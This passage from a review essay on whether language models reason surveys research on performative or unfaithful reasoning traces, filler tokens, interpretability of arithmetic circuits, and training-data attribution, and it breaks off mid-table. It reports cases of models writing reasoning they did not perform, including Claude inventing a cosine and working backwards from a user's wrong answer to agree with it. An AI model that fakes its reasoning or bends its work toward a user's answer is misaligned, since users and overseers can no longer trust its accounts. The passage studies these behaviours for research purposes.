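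A step with a low score may still have been useful. In the pupil's division of 952 by 7, a model that has to answer straight after the first remainder may give 136 almost no probability whether that remainder is 2 or 3. The step would then score close to zero, even though all the later working depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The deletion test has a similar weakness. Once the later lines contain the 42 and the 6, the model can reach the answer without the first remainder, but it may have needed that remainder to write those lines.

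A training experiment gives better evidence that some of the text was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its average trace then shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

When He and colleagues erased the entire traces of open reasoning models on MATH and AIME problems, accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in a trace did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace. When the researchers gave the models only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so these tests show that the models rely on the trace for the answer, but they don't show which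 steps produced it.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point in a trace at which a model reaches its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and used three methods:

- They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity.
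- They cut the trace short and made the model answer.
- They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and say whether it already pointed to an answer.

If the probe can find the answer well before a reader can, Boppana and colleagues call the text between those two points performative. The result depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually.

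The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply accuracy rose for the probe and for the reader as the trace went on. A difference near zero means the internal answer and the text developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it dropped less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so the model's text and internal answer didn't match closely even on hard questions.

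In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to name a historical term. From the first step, the probe assigned over 90% probability to the answer the model eventually chose, yet the model wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first favoured the Python 2 answer, then switched when the model wrote about the difference between the versions. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 seemed to rely more on their traces. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance even on the easier questions.

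When the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout a trace, the trace was probably for display. About 2% of steps in these traces contained a reconsideration (such as "wait"), a sudden realization or a change of direction, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. However, the remarks didn't consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so it isn't clear that the remarks caused the model to change its answer.

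Both accounts are consistent with an early answer to a recall question, because there is little to work out. The gradual rise on hard questions is more informative. It shows that the answer depended on something that happened while the model was writing, so the written steps were not only for display. But the same rise would appear whether the model used those steps as a workspace or only needed the extra computing time.

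### What models can do without writing

An experiment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps separate the effect of written steps from the effect of extra tokens alone. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. The model got 45% right when it had to answer at once, 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 90.6% when it could write a trace of up to 12,000 tokens.

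The type of filler hardly mattered. Rows of dots gave 50%, while meaningless Latin and repeating the problem each gave 51%. So unlike Claude 2, newer models can benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites another of Greenblatt's findings, that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. But on randomly generated arithmetic, counting to 100 lowered the model's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

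On the competition problems, filler gave Opus 4.5 only about an eighth of the gain that writing out steps did. Too little filler doesn't explain the difference, since 3,000 filler numbers did no better than 300. This suggests that most of the gain came from the content of the trace. The result shows what Opus 4.5 can do now, though the model might learn to use filler better, as the network trained by Pfau and colleagues did.

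The comparison also counts against one of Kambhampati's arguments. He told Quanta Magazine that it makes no sense for a language model to describe real steps before giving a solution, because this is much harder for it than guessing. On more than 40% of Greenblatt's problems, guessing the solution failed and writing steps first succeeded. The words could still have acted as a cue that helped the model retrieve an answer, and researchers would have to change intermediate results in the traces to tell whether they were a cue or a workspace. But a cue can't explain success on tasks where the model had no answer to retrieve, such as long running sums. DeepSeek-R1 did far better on these than DeepSeek-V3, which answered immediately.

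Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* measures the difficulty of math problems a model can solve without writing any steps by how long a person would take to solve them. Opus 4.5 can solve about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor 3.5 minutes, and this time has been doubling about every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them. One problem in this range asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. With the problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 105 (7 × 5 × 3) without writing any steps. It did not correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

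Memorization can make a model look better at solving problems without written steps than it is. On older problems from MATH, the AIME and a related competition, Opus 4.5 got between 80% and 90% right without writing any steps, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Greenblatt suspected that it had memorized them, so he built the new set. The same problem may affect the experiments on decorative steps, which also used MATH and older AIME problems. If a model remembers an answer, changing its written steps will often have little effect, but we can't infer from this how it solves problems it hasn't seen.

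### False traces and readable ones

A model can write a false trace and still calculate its answer. The network trained on swapped traces described a search of the wrong maze and then gave a correct path, and the network that wrote only dots had added pairs of numbers. In both cases, as when a model adds by one method and reports another, the trace doesn't explain the answer, but the answer may still come from a procedure. A trace with a wrong step may still serve as a workspace, because the model may use other results written there.

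A readable and correct trace doesn't show that the model calculated anything. DeepSeek-R1 went through all the options in a history question after its internal activity already indicated the answer. A model that has memorized a competition problem could write out a flawless solution without working it out. Readers find such a trace convincing because a person who wrote it would probably have done the work.

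If a model correctly gives the final order of a set of cups after too many rearrangements for its layers to track in one pass, its trace must contain intermediate results, even if no one can read them. When a task might fit within the layers, such as adding two numbers, we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model computed it there or in the written steps.

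## What can be seen inside the model

Researchers who have a model's files can record everything the network computes while adding two numbers, change any part of it, and let the network continue from there. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, contrast this with the study of brains, where nobody has such access. With this access, researchers can test directly whether a network that answers 68 + 57 immediately has carried a 1.

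The researchers first guess a procedure, such as column addition, and look for a part of the activity that might hold the carry. They then run the network on two sums. In 68 + 57 the carry is 1, and in 61 + 52 it is 0. They copy the suspected part from the second run into the first and let the network finish. If the network adds in columns and they have found the carry, its answer changes from 125 to 115. The technical name for this is an interchange intervention. For a sum *b* and another sum *s*, the network passes if

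network(*b*, with the part copied from *s*) = procedure(*b*, with the carry taken from *s*)

A perfect match requires this for every pair of sums. In practice researchers test a sample and report the share of pairs that pass.

Copying is necessary because activity can contain information that the network never uses. A probe can show that the carry is present, but only copying tests whether the network uses it. *Reasoning Theater*, for example, used probes to find a model's answer early in its trace, but those probes could not show how the model had reached it.

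### A clock with 113 hours

One of the most complete accounts of a learned procedure comes from a very small network. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. On this clock, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 − 113 = 12. The network saw only sums and answers. It learned to add by turning the hands of a clock:

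1. It represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. These are the coordinates of a hand that goes round *k* times while *a* counts from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine. The hand now points to the sum, and any full turn has dropped out by itself.
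3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single hand does not clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 13 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 12. With *k* = 41, 13 scores only −0.65, but 23 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several hands that turn at different speeds, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

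When Nanda and colleagues removed these few frequencies from the network's activity, it could no longer add, while removing everything else did little harm. This is good evidence that the network contains the method and depends on it. The range of problems the method covers is easier to establish here than anywhere else in this debate, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums on the clock and a computer can run them all.

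Small networks can learn ordinary addition too. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers. The researchers fully verified how it works, then inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combined network to add and subtract. The larger network reused much of the addition machinery for both tasks. These results show that a transformer can learn a procedure from examples, but both networks were small and trained on little except arithmetic. A language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else it learns from text.

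### 36 + 59 in a working language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognize. The researchers used the substitute to draw a diagram of which features affect which. The diagram describes the substitute, so they tested its predictions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

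For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such carry in the diagram. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. If so, the predictive account may fit Claude's explanation but not its arithmetic.

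The exact path also works where nothing in the text looks like a sum. A feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time of 6 minutes past the hour.

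The journal date is hard to reconcile with the predictive account. A reference list and a page of sums are very different texts, and if the model went by how each usually looks, we would not expect it to use the same part for both. The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly answered 27, and the diagram shows features for 4 + 5 feeding into the multiplication while other features suppress the answer 9.

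### Whether many partial rules make a procedure

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for a general algorithm for arithmetic in several open language models. They found instead many neurons that each followed a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might respond when the result lies within a certain interval and raise the probability of the numbers in that interval, while another might respond to a pattern in the final digits. No single rule gives the answer, but several together raise the probability of the correct number. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

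The three conditions give a mixed answer, though the phrase seems to favor the predictive account. Claude's partial results, "about 92" and "ends in 5", are present in its activity, and the swap in the journal reference shows that later results depend on at least one of them in the right way. The remaining condition is range. If the two rules together identify the correct answer for every pair of two-digit numbers, they are a procedure for two-digit sums, even if no school teaches it. If they favor the correct answer only most of the time, the model has a procedure only for the kinds of sums where they always do.

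If each rule covered just one sum, the model would be looking answers up in a table. The feature for a 6 and a 9 is much more general. Ten numbers below 100 end in 6 and ten end in 9, so the feature applies to 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, counting both orders. But a rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to add very long numbers. A model that relies on such rules should therefore fail on long sums unless it writes out steps, and several of the small models that Barman and colleagues tested failed just beyond the lengths they were trained on.

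Researchers disagree on how to describe the way models do even these short sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that medium-sized language models place numbers on a spiral and add them by rotation, much as the clock network does. This may be compatible with a bag of heuristics, since a rule about final digits is also a rule about position on a circle with ten marks. Two sets of researchers may also be able to fit different algorithms to the same activity.

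### A middle step that can be replaced

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But a model might have been trained on enough similar sentences to go straight from Dallas to Austin.

The diagram contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed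 the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then replaced the middle step. They ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the original sentence, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the sentence, so a system relying only on how such sentences usually end should still have favoured Austin. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, although some required a stronger intervention.

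The test shows that a middle result is present for this sentence and that the answer depends on it, but not how widely the model works this way. A model could take both steps for large American cities and rely on a memorized sentence for others. The direct connection suggests that memorized material contributes to the answer even in this example.

Claude also planned some words before writing them. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a different planned word at the line break, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. Choosing a rhyme isn't a procedure with a right answer, but the finding shows that a model that gives probabilities for one token at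 a time can still settle on a later word first and then write towards it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

### A cosine worked out backwards

The same model can also write down a calculation that it did not do, but it does not always do so. Lindsey and colleagues gave it problems with the same layout, one of which was to find the square root of 0.64, multiply by 5 and round down. The features that led to its first step, 0.8, included ones for the square root of 64, so the model did work out the root that it wrote down.

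In another problem, the first step was to find the cosine of 23,423, which the model has no way to calculate in its layers. It wrote down a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it. As the predictive account describes, the model supplied a number because a worked solution has one at that point.

In another version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces the user's answer when multiplied by 5. The diagram shows that the model got 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. It had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. In radians, the actual cosine is about 0.755, which makes the correct answer 3.

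Working backwards like this is a calculation, since the model got the 0.8 from the 4 by division. But the procedure is a way of agreeing with the user, and it would have produced an equally tidy solution for any wrong answer between 0 and 5. The square root and the cosine look like the same kind of step to a reader, but Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the generative account for the square root and the predictive account for the cosine. It fits neither neatly when a hint gives it an answer to reach.

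### How free the mapping may be

All of this evidence relies on a mapping from the network's activity to the steps of a procedure, so researchers have to decide which activity counts as the carry, or as Texas. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes explicit that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen alignment between the two. Putnam's labels for the rock raised the same problem, which also applies to neural networks because nobody knows in advance how they encode a value.

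Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the mapping, passing the interchange test shows nothing about how a network works. Under a few assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that for every possible answer, some activity leads to it. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then run the algorithm itself. It recovers both inputs from the activity, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and inserts activity that makes the network give that answer.

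This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They searched Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for an algorithm that first determines whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse, then picks a name accordingly. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, they found a perfect match in networks that still had random parameters and could not do the task.

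One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate the activity before picking out a part of it. Such a mapping is too simple to run the algorithm by itself. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. But researchers who use only linear mappings may miss results that a network stores in a more complicated form. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings could no longer find the intermediate comparisons in the third layer, but non-linear ones still could. The scores alone cannot show whether the non-linear mappings found comparisons that were present in the network or created them.

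Another check is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names that were not used to fit it, the match failed. A mapping that had found the model's own record of word order should have worked for any names. This check takes little work, and so does repeating the search on an untrained network. If the search finds the algorithm there too, the algorithm came from the mapping.

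Even linear mappings can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. Suppose this neuron holds −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while a separate direction in the activity, which controls the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A mapping can treat the diagonal between the two as a single feature. A test that copies this feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 3. The verb direction goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "the man are". The test wrongly suggests that the model picks its verbs by gender.

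Sutter and colleagues found false features of this kind in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a network that implements an algorithm must behave like it under such swaps, but that this behaviour doesn't prove the network implements the algorithm.

This objection applies less to the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues did not fit their mapping to the outcome they were testing. They trained the features to reproduce the model's activity, labelled them by the texts in which they respond, and settled the labels before making any changes. They did not select the California features for their ability to produce "Sacramento". The feature for a 6 and a 9, labelled from its response to sums, also behaved as expected in a journal reference. But with labels fixed in advance, researchers see only what their features happen to separate.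 Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. Their method also does not explain where the model directs its attention, which can be an important part of the computation.

### Coffee, stew and people

Most everyday reasoning has no agreed procedure to look for inside a model. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", with a choice of "warmer" or "colder". The answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People got 71% right. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their own mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

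Both people and models were sensitive to details that should not matter. When the scene had coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scene had stew instead. The models made many of the same mistakes. Gemma-4-12b was the closest to people, and its accuracy across types of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs.

The researchers then looked inside Gemma and 14 other models for the source of their resemblance to people. They examined attention heads, which draw information from other positions in the text. For each problem, they wrote versions that changed the content but not the answer (replacing a painting with a mountain) and versions that changed the relation that matters (replacing north with south). They copied the activity of one head at a time from an altered version into the original and measured how much the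 model's answer shifted. Some heads responded mainly to content and others mainly to the abstract relation. Switching off the content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the resemblance, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that if such errors proved models don't really reason, they would prove the same about people. They are right to reject a double standard. The evidence from the attention heads is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers mainly measured resemblance to people, whose answers differ between problems about coffee and problems about stew. A head that doesn't respond to that difference can't reproduce it, so the content-sensitive heads were almost bound to explain more of the human pattern. Switching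 them off also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off the abstract heads did, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Even a system with a perfect procedure would need parts that register the contents of each problem, just as an adder needs parts that read the digits.

The coffee and stew cases are evidence against one particular procedure, checking whether the food was on the stove and answering accordingly. That rule would treat the two alike, and neither most people nor most of these models applied it across the whole range of foods. But sensitivity to content is a broader idea than the predictive account, which ties a model's answers to what is typical in text. The models still resembled people after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were and how predictable they were to a small language model.

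DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of the problems right, well above the human average, but resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract ones, but they did not look inside either model.

### Larger models and partial views

In larger models, researchers can now read intermediate results better than they can trace whole procedures. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. Anthropic describes a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved lens more reliably finds the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning, though they call the work preliminary. The lens is a linear map at each layer, so it can't do much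 of the reasoning itself. But a readout shows only that an intermediate value is present, so researchers still have to change the value and check whether the answer changes to show that the model used it.

Full explanations have turned out to be much harder. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as their main goal, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's activity into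 text is going better, but the team does not yet trust tools that do this as a main safeguard.

Researchers can show that a model carries out a particular procedure on one task without explaining the whole model. For the clock network and the Dallas sentence, they needed to understand only the parts involved. But nobody has traced a procedure from beginning to end for a long proof by a leading model, and the model's written reasoning may become a poorer substitute for that. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the work now happens inside the model, where researchers can see only pieces of it.

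## What training gives a model: stored answers, reusable steps or search

Long solutions are still too complicated to trace through a model's internal activity, but researchers can also study what the model learned from. Training might give a model stored answers, steps it can combine in new ways, or a way of trying different approaches until one works. Stored answers would fit the predictive account, while steps or searches that reliably lead to the right answer would be the procedures that the generative account requires.

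### Approximate retrieval and renamed puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A language model blends texts that resemble the question instead of returning a stored record exactly, as a database does. It can therefore write something new, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has seen. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He calls such models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old kind of language model that uses only the last few words to predict what usually comes next.

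If a model answers by recalling similar problems, it should do worse when a familiar problem no longer looks familiar. Kambhampati's group tested this with planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block puzzles, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers renamed the actions and objects. The rules were the same, and ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the renamed puzzles.

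Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the test on newer models. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and made a second version of each task with random strings in place of all the names. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
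|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

The results for GPT-4.1 fit the hypothesis well, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Gemini's traces show that it often recognized the puzzle behind the random strings, for example identifying a grid with boxes to push as Sokoban. This happened in four of the eight kinds of task. In the other four, where it never recognized the puzzle, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. It wrote longer traces for the renamed tasks, so the ordinary names had helped somewhat.

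A defender of approximate retrieval could answer that newer models match problems by structure rather than wording. That may be true, but researchers would then have to choose a measure of structural similarity in advance, as they must for typicality.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind a model's answers. The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That would take a full training run for every document, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

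influence of document x = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The part −H⁻¹ ∇L(x) estimates how the model's parameters would shift if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f turns this shift into a change in f, the log-probability of the model's answer. To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

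They applied the formula to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to five million documents sampled from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, such as what (7 − 4) × 7 equals. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

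For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included a short JavaScript program and a textbook exercise with the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Code or mathematics like this was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but this was mostly not true of factual questions.

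This is good evidence that the models didn't look up the answers to these simple problems. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider it unlikely. Their conclusion that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval" goes further than their evidence. Many of the influential documents contained similar arithmetic with other numbers. If Kambhampati is right, a model would blend such documents through approximate retrieval, which doesn't require the finished answer to be in the training text.

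*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies a similar method to the worked examples developers use after next-token training. Hard mathematics examples and easy programming examples improved performance in both fields, as did passages exploring several approaches to a problem. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links training examples to particular circuits inside a model, then changes the training data to check whether the circuits form differently. It also cites earlier evidence that the complexity and variety of training data affect whether a model learns shortcuts or systematic rules.

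### Learning steps instead of whole solutions

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) explain in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* how next-token prediction could teach a model reusable steps. They place pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at two ends of a scale. A model can learn to reason step by step if the next token in the training texts depends only on the last few tokens. If the next token depends on a lot of earlier text, the model has to rely on how the whole text resembles other texts.

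A small graph shows why this matters. Suppose that every trace follows the arrows from start to end:

start → A or B → C → D or E → F → G or H → end

Each fork has four arrows, two leading out and two leading back together, so three forks have 12 arrows and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. The traces "start A C D F G end" and "start B C E F H end" together use all 12 arrows. A model that learns the arrows from these two traces can also write the other six routes. Twenty forks would have 80 arrows and 1,048,576 routes, but ten random traces would usually cover every arrow.

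The example works because the steps after C are the same whether a route reaches C from A or from B. If the right continuation depended on every earlier choice, two routes would share no arrows after they first differ. A learner would then have to see about a million routes or guess from similar ones.

Nadgir and colleagues studied the general case, in which each point of the graph is a stretch of the *w* most recent tokens. They proved three things:

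- To cover all but a share ε of the routes, a learner needs on average at most (number of arrows) / ε random traces.
- Some of these graphs have far more routes than arrows, and the ratio of arrows to routes shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows.
- In such graphs, routes of at most 2*w* + 1 steps cover all the arrows, even though the longest routes are much longer.

For a vocabulary of 40 tokens and *w* = 2, their formulas give at most 32,800 arrows and at least 4 × 10²⁰ routes. On average, at most 656,000 random traces would cover 95% of the routes. Every arrow lies on a route of at most five steps, but the longest route has at least 74 steps.

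The theorems concern which arrows appear in the training data, not whether a network learns them, so the researchers trained small transformers on such graphs. The networks learned over 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them. A route counted as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all routes were equally likely. The number of training traces the networks needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows.

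In another experiment, the researchers swapped the tokens around according to their position, so the same arrow looked different in different parts of a trace. The networks then needed many more examples, in line with the larger number of different-looking arrows. A network that had learned the swapping rule would have needed no more examples than before, so these networks had learned the transitions as they appeared in the text rather than the simpler rule behind them.

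The graph is a kind of n-gram model, so a system that fits Kambhampati's phrase could still follow a procedure. A system that retrieved the right digit and carry for every column could add numbers of any length. For a system to follow a procedure, though, the recent text it depends on has to contain the results that the next step needs. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word also uses only the last few words, but it isn't following a procedure.

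### Equations with and without intermediate results

Nadgir and colleagues tested this with equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. To solve this one, you subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13 and divide by 2, which gives x = 10. They trained versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 50,000 examples each. Some versions wrote only the operations, while others also wrote the new equation after each operation, such as −4(2x + 13) = −132 after the first.

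| What the model wrote | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 56.4% |
| Operations, then the answer | 58.7% |
| Operations and the new equation each time | 97.3% |

Listing the operations before answering hardly improved on answering at once, even though such a list looks like reasoning. Of the correct answers that followed a list, 16.6% came after wrong operations. The model that wrote out each equation never reached a correct answer through wrong steps. When the researchers replaced one of its equations with one from another problem, it usually went on to solve the new one, which shows that its later steps depended on what it had written, as a procedure requires. Its accuracy held up on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training examples, but dropped considerably on longer ones. Even this model didn't learn from short examples a method that works at any length.

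A model that depends on its written results is vulnerable to errors in them. The researchers sometimes inserted a random operation, such as "add 5 to both sides", which doesn't change the solution but has to be undone later. With a 30% chance of an insertion at each step, the model that wrote out the equations solved 190 problems, while the one that wrote only operations solved 428. Errors in one equation carried over into the next, whereas the other model's answers had never depended much on its steps. A complete procedure for solving equations would cope with an unnecessary operation, so the failures also show that the model had learned to handle only the kinds of equation it usually encountered. Nadgir and colleagues recommend training models to write out intermediate results at moderate intervals.

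More text alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. In a second task, the model had to work out where people in a story would look for an object. It got 86.6% right when it recorded what everyone believed after each event, but only 43.8% when it wrote nearly as much text retelling the story with comments and no such record.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary reasoning models depend mainly on recent text by letting Qwen3-14B see only the question and the latest part of its trace. The model kept 75% of its normal accuracy when it could see the last 70 tokens on GSM8K, 400 on MATH problems and 900 on graduate-level science questions. Correct traces for these tests were roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens long. When it saw the same number of tokens picked at random from the trace, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy. Each part of a trace therefore seems to build mostly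 on the part just before it. This fits step-by-step reasoning, but a model that had memorized some of the answers could also do without most of its trace.

### What rewarding correct answers changes

Unlike next-token prediction, reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards correct attempts however unusual they are. In a position paper on reasoning traces, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe this training as compiling the checking program's signal into the model. Before the training, a developer can have the model make many guesses and use a program to pick out the correct one. Afterwards, more of the model's guesses would pass the program's check, so part of the search for a good solution has already happened in training.

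Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, wanted to know whether this training lets a model solve anything new. They measured pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time,

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To estimate pass-at-*k*, they had a model write *n* attempts, counted the correct ones and calculated the chance that *k* attempts picked at random would include at least one correct one. For example, if only one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass-at-2 is 50%.

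They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on the same problems as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
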